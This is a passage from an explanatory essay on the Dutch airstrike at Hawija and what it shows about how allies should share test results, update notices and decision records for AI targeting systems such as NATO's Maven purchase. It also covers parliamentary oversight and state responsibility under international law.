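The commission does not think the Americans deliberately hid a warning from the Dutch, because restricting such material to the Five Eyes was normal practice. The warning might not have changed the decision, since all the American agencies accepted the target and the planners chose smaller bombs partly to protect the neighbourhood. The Dutch could also have learned some of this without access to secret intelligence. People commonly lived as well as worked in the industrial zones of Iraqi cities, and a UN-linked migration agency had publicly reported that displaced people were arriving in Hawija. The commission thinks a well-prepared unit should have known this.

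Dutch intelligence officers had warned about this dependence before the bombing. In an addendum, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) describes an October 2014 message in which a Dutch officer in Qatar complained of having to trust the estimate of civilian harm for another strike. The Americans would not let the officer see the calculation. That month, the Dutch military intelligence service told the chief of defence that Dutch staff who assessed American information had no access to the data behind it.

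A stronger Dutch intelligence position would have required dozens of extra staff, a few million euros and nine months to a year. More intelligence officers would have exceeded the troop number the government had already given parliament, and taking them from other missions would have weakened those missions. Dutch intelligence staff began helping to assess targets at the centre in Qatar only in mid-2016, about a year after the bombing.

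The Hawija strike happened two years before Project Maven began. But if a score from 0 to 100 had replaced the CIA's sources, the Dutch officer's position would have been much the same, with a right to refuse and hardly any information to base a refusal on.

### What the Dutch parliament heard

For more than four years, the Dutch public did not know that the Netherlands had carried out the attack. American investigators found within weeks that reports of civilian deaths were credible, and the Dutch ministry received their initial report on 15 June 2015. Ministers still gave parliament incorrect information that year. The government first publicly acknowledged about 70 deaths in November 2019, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed the Dutch role.

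Later answers contained more errors. DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that Jeanine Hennis, the defence minister in 2015, told MPs that the pilot could have aborted the mission. The commission explains that pilots could do this when supporting troops on the ground, but not in a planned attack like Hawija, where the pilot released the bombs from far away at night and had to trust the planning. In May 2020 the ministry told parliament that the officer with the veto had consulted a Dutch legal adviser, and that experts had separately assessed the risk of further explosions. The commission found no sign that either had happened.

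In *Motie over politieke afronding Hawija-dossier en bijbehorende verantwoording*, two members of parliament, Nordkamp and Van Baarle (2025), wrote that the commission had found that information was repeatedly wrong, incomplete and late. The peace organisation PAX also emphasises that senior officials withheld important facts for years.

American secrecy explains only part of this. The ministry could have found out whether a Dutch lawyer had been in the room without the CIA's permission. The Americans were also sometimes more open than the ministry. In December 2019 the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told parliament that the American command's statistics did not include the 70 deaths. A spokesman for that command told Dutch journalists that the statistics did include them, and the US defense secretary later confirmed that the published total had included them since April 2017.

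The ministry also obstructed the commission. In November 2022 it said that a video from the morning after the attack no longer existed, because staff had judged it irrelevant and recorded over it. In March 2025, two months after the commission published its report, the ministry announced that it had found the video at a Dutch air base. It showed that the bombing had wiped out the industrial zone and destroyed part of a residential area. The commission reopened its inquiry and concluded that officials and soldiers had hindered its search for the truth, and that the ministry's conduct had unacceptably impeded parliamentary oversight. Since the ministry could not find its own video for years, it may also struggle to find the logs of an ally's software.

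Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans gave the cabinet's formal reply to the first report in a letter (Minister van Defensie, 2025). According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025), he accepted all the recommendations, apologised for the harm and admitted that the ministry should have told parliament more about the limits of its own intelligence. Compensation is still in dispute. An April 2026 report, listed in NL Times' *Hawija*, found that the government was ignoring available information to avoid compensating victims.

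### NATO's principles and its version of Maven

The nearest thing to a common standard for allied AI comes from NATO. In October 2021 its defence ministers adopted six principles of responsible use:

- Lawfulness means that allies follow national and international law when they develop and use AI.
- Responsibility and accountability require clear human responsibility for AI applications.
- Explainability and traceability require applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with ways to verify and assess them.
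- Reliability requires well-defined uses, and testing within those uses throughout a system's life.
- Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.
- Bias mitigation requires steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data.

The third principle combines explainability and traceability into one requirement, although a system can have either without the other. The word "appropriately" leaves each ally to decide how much understanding is enough. The principles also do not set a maximum error rate or list what a decision record must contain, so two allies could both claim to follow them while one keeps full records and the other almost none.

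NATO has some arrangements for checking AI systems. In 2022 the allies created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help apply the principles, and in 2023 the board began work on a certification standard. NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI, which suggests that the existing arrangements were not enough. These steps are evidence that NATO intends to check systems, but it has not published a certificate or audit for any targeting system.

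In March 2025 NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase took six months from setting out the requirement, one of the fastest in its history, and that it planned to start using the system within 30 days. The announced uses include targeting, planning and combining intelligence. NATO could have run useful tests in six months, but no error rate for this version is public, nor is any assessment of it against the six principles. It is also unclear how closely the NATO version matches the American one, so even good American test results might not apply to it.

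Because NATO bought the system, it can write access to logs, test results and notice of updates into its contract, an option the Dutch lacked in 2015. The terms are not public, and a member of a national parliament who wants to see them has to ask a minister whose country is one of 32 in the alliance. NATO's commanders answer to the North Atlantic Council, where member governments decide by consensus, while the NATO Parliamentary Assembly can only make recommendations. If the system recommends a baker's truck as a target for a Dutch aircraft, the Dutch parliament can question its own minister but cannot summon NATO's commander.

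### Helping another state break the law

A state that only supplies data or a base for another state's unlawful strike can still be responsible for helping. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the two main conditions are that the helping state knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and that the act would also be wrongful if that state had committed it. A breach of a treaty that binds only the attacker therefore doesn't count, but the basic duties to protect civilians bind every state. The International Court of Justice treated Article 16 as customary law in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia.

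Lawyers disagree about how much the helping state must know, and whether it must also intend to make the violation easier. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state giving aid does not normally assume the risk that the other state will misuse it.

Knowing a system's error rate probably isn't enough under Article 16. Suppose an ally supplies radio data to a system that nominates 1,000 targets, and knows that about 20 will be wrong. The ally doesn't necessarily know of 20 violations, because an honest mistake made after all feasible checks is not a violation. Its position would be much worse if its liaison officer reported that the other country's staff were approving targets in three seconds without opening the video. Information about how people use the system may therefore matter more than information about the model.

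Under this rule, an ally that never asks how its data is used may find it easier to deny that it knew. Other law partly makes up for this. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires states to "ensure respect" for the conventions, which the ICRC interprets as a duty to use their influence to prevent violations by others, including their partners. The United States rejects such a broad duty. In 2014, the European Court of Human Rights also ruled against Poland for hosting a secret CIA prison, because Poland ought to have known that the prisoners were at serious risk of ill-treatment. That case concerned people on Polish soil, so the ruling may not extend to a data link used for strikes abroad.

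National courts have been cautious about judging an ally. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal refused to examine whether British officials could lawfully pass intelligence to the United States for drone strikes in Pakistan, largely because doing so would have required it to condemn American conduct. In July 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from two Yemenis about American drone operations that used Ramstein air base in Germany. But it accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. Evidence that an ally's software repeatedly led to careless strikes could help claimants meet the second condition.

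Courts have fewer reasons to hold back when their own country's aircraft dropped the bombs. The Dutch state has lost the Chora case, and relatives of people killed at Hawija are also suing it. A state that relied on an ally's intelligence may have to defend a strike with evidence it never saw or cannot show a judge without the ally's permission.

### What allies can exchange without source code

Source code would be of limited use to most allies, since engineers who have the whole model still cannot explain its scores. Test results are more useful if they give the software version, the terrain, the number of independent trials and the false alarms as well as the overall accuracy. The owner would have to keep these figures from the enemy, but allies already share many secrets with each other.

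Good test results can't rule out every rare mistake. If coalition aircraft fly 41,000 sorties and the allies will accept at most one misidentification, the error rate can be no higher than about one in 41,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 123,000 independent trials without an error to show this with 95% confidence. Nobody is likely to run that many, which is a good argument for safe corridors and backup codes that protect crews when the software is wrong.

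Shared trials let allies test the conditions that matter to them. Suppose five allies each supply pictures of 600 ordinary vehicles from their own territory, and the detector raises no false alarm. Each ally alone can say that the false-alarm rate is at most about one in 200, and together they can say it is at most one in 1,000. But the combined figure applies to the mixture of all five places, so if only Norway's vehicles stood in snow, the limit the allies have shown for snow is still about one in 200. The allies should also keep their test pictures secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them. The owner can keep the model's weights private, because it need only run the model on the pictures and return the results.

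Decision records are harder to share because they can expose sources. But at Hawija, the Dutch needed to know that the CIA had pointed out the risk to the neighbourhood, that nobody had established how much explosive the target held, and how the planners had calculated the expected harm. They did not need the names of the CIA's informants. When an AI system nominates a target, an ally could receive the age of the newest picture, the detector's second-ranked label, the number of independent sources and a list of what the staff had checked. Allies also need to agree in advance what they may show to a parliamentary committee or a judge. Intelligence partners normally need the originator's consent to pass material on, so a minister could have the full file and be unable to show it to either.

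With little effort, the owner can tell its partners that it has installed a new version, what it changed and which tests it repeated. In a war where engineers retrain models overnight, the notice might arrive only hours before the first strike using the new version, but an ally could at least check target nominations more carefully until it had seen some results.

A national veto is the strongest of these protections because it can stop a strike, but it works only if the person who holds it has the means to disagree. That person needs a lawyer and an intelligence specialist, as well as the independent source and the time that any reviewer needs. Dutch aircraft used weapons about 2,100 times over roughly 33 months of operations in Iraq and Syria, or about twice a day. If AI allowed the coalition to give the Dutch 40 targets a day, the same staff would have a twentieth of the time for each.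 The Netherlands would then have to send more staff, accept fewer targets or approve most of them on trust.

### Would different standards split a coalition?

Some allies may insist on tests and records that others consider too slow. Suppose the Dutch parliament forbids its forces to strike an AI-nominated target without confirmation from an independent source, while the American command will not wait for it. Dutch crews would not join some attacks, American crews would take more of the risk, and each side could come to resent the other. A shared targeting system would make this worse if staff had to remember which country could act on which recommendation.

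Coalitions have coped with similar differences before. Most NATO members have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, for example, and the treaty allows them to fight alongside countries that have not. In its account of the Hawija strike, the commission describes an early planning meeting at which partners could say whether they were willing in principle to attack a target. Some may have asked for smaller bombs. A country that refuses one kind of target can still take another, refuel aircraft or guard a base. Different standards for AI are more likely to divide allies between striking nominated targets and doing other jobs than to break up the coalition. That division would still weaken the coalition somewhat, especially if only a few members had the right weapon.

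Allies have always acted on secrets they could not check, so demanding more from a machine than from the CIA can look inconsistent. But the Dutch strike on Hawija shows the weakness of that practice. The Dutch assessed the legality of their strikes largely on trust, and when the intelligence turned out to be incomplete, they could neither explain the gap nor see the document that mentioned the risk.

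AI makes that kind of trust harder to justify in two ways. When the Dutch could not see the CIA's reasons, someone in Washington could, and an investigator with the right clearance could question that person. If a neural network scored the truck, there may be no one who can explain the score. Software can also repeat one mistake across hundreds of nominations, while a bad informant usually affects only a few. But AI is easier to trust in one respect, because an ally can test a detector on 3,000 vehicles, which it could never do with an informant. An owner that allows such tests may deserve more confidence than a secretive intelligence service. If it refuses, it is asking its allies for more trust than the CIA asked of the Dutch.

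Allies will have more influence over the terms before they join a war than after. In his letter, Brekelmans promised to seek letters of intent from the Netherlands' regular coalition partners, which would settle matters such as the reporting of civilian casualties before a coalition forms. Just Security calls this a major step forward. It also urges European allies to consider the risk of relying on American intelligence while the United States cuts back its own protections for civilians. The letters of intent could also cover AI, with a right to test results, notice of updates and a copy of the decision record after any strike that may have killed civilians. If the United States refused some of these terms, a small country with six F-16s could not force it to accept them, but the government could tell parliament which ones were refused before sending the aircraft.
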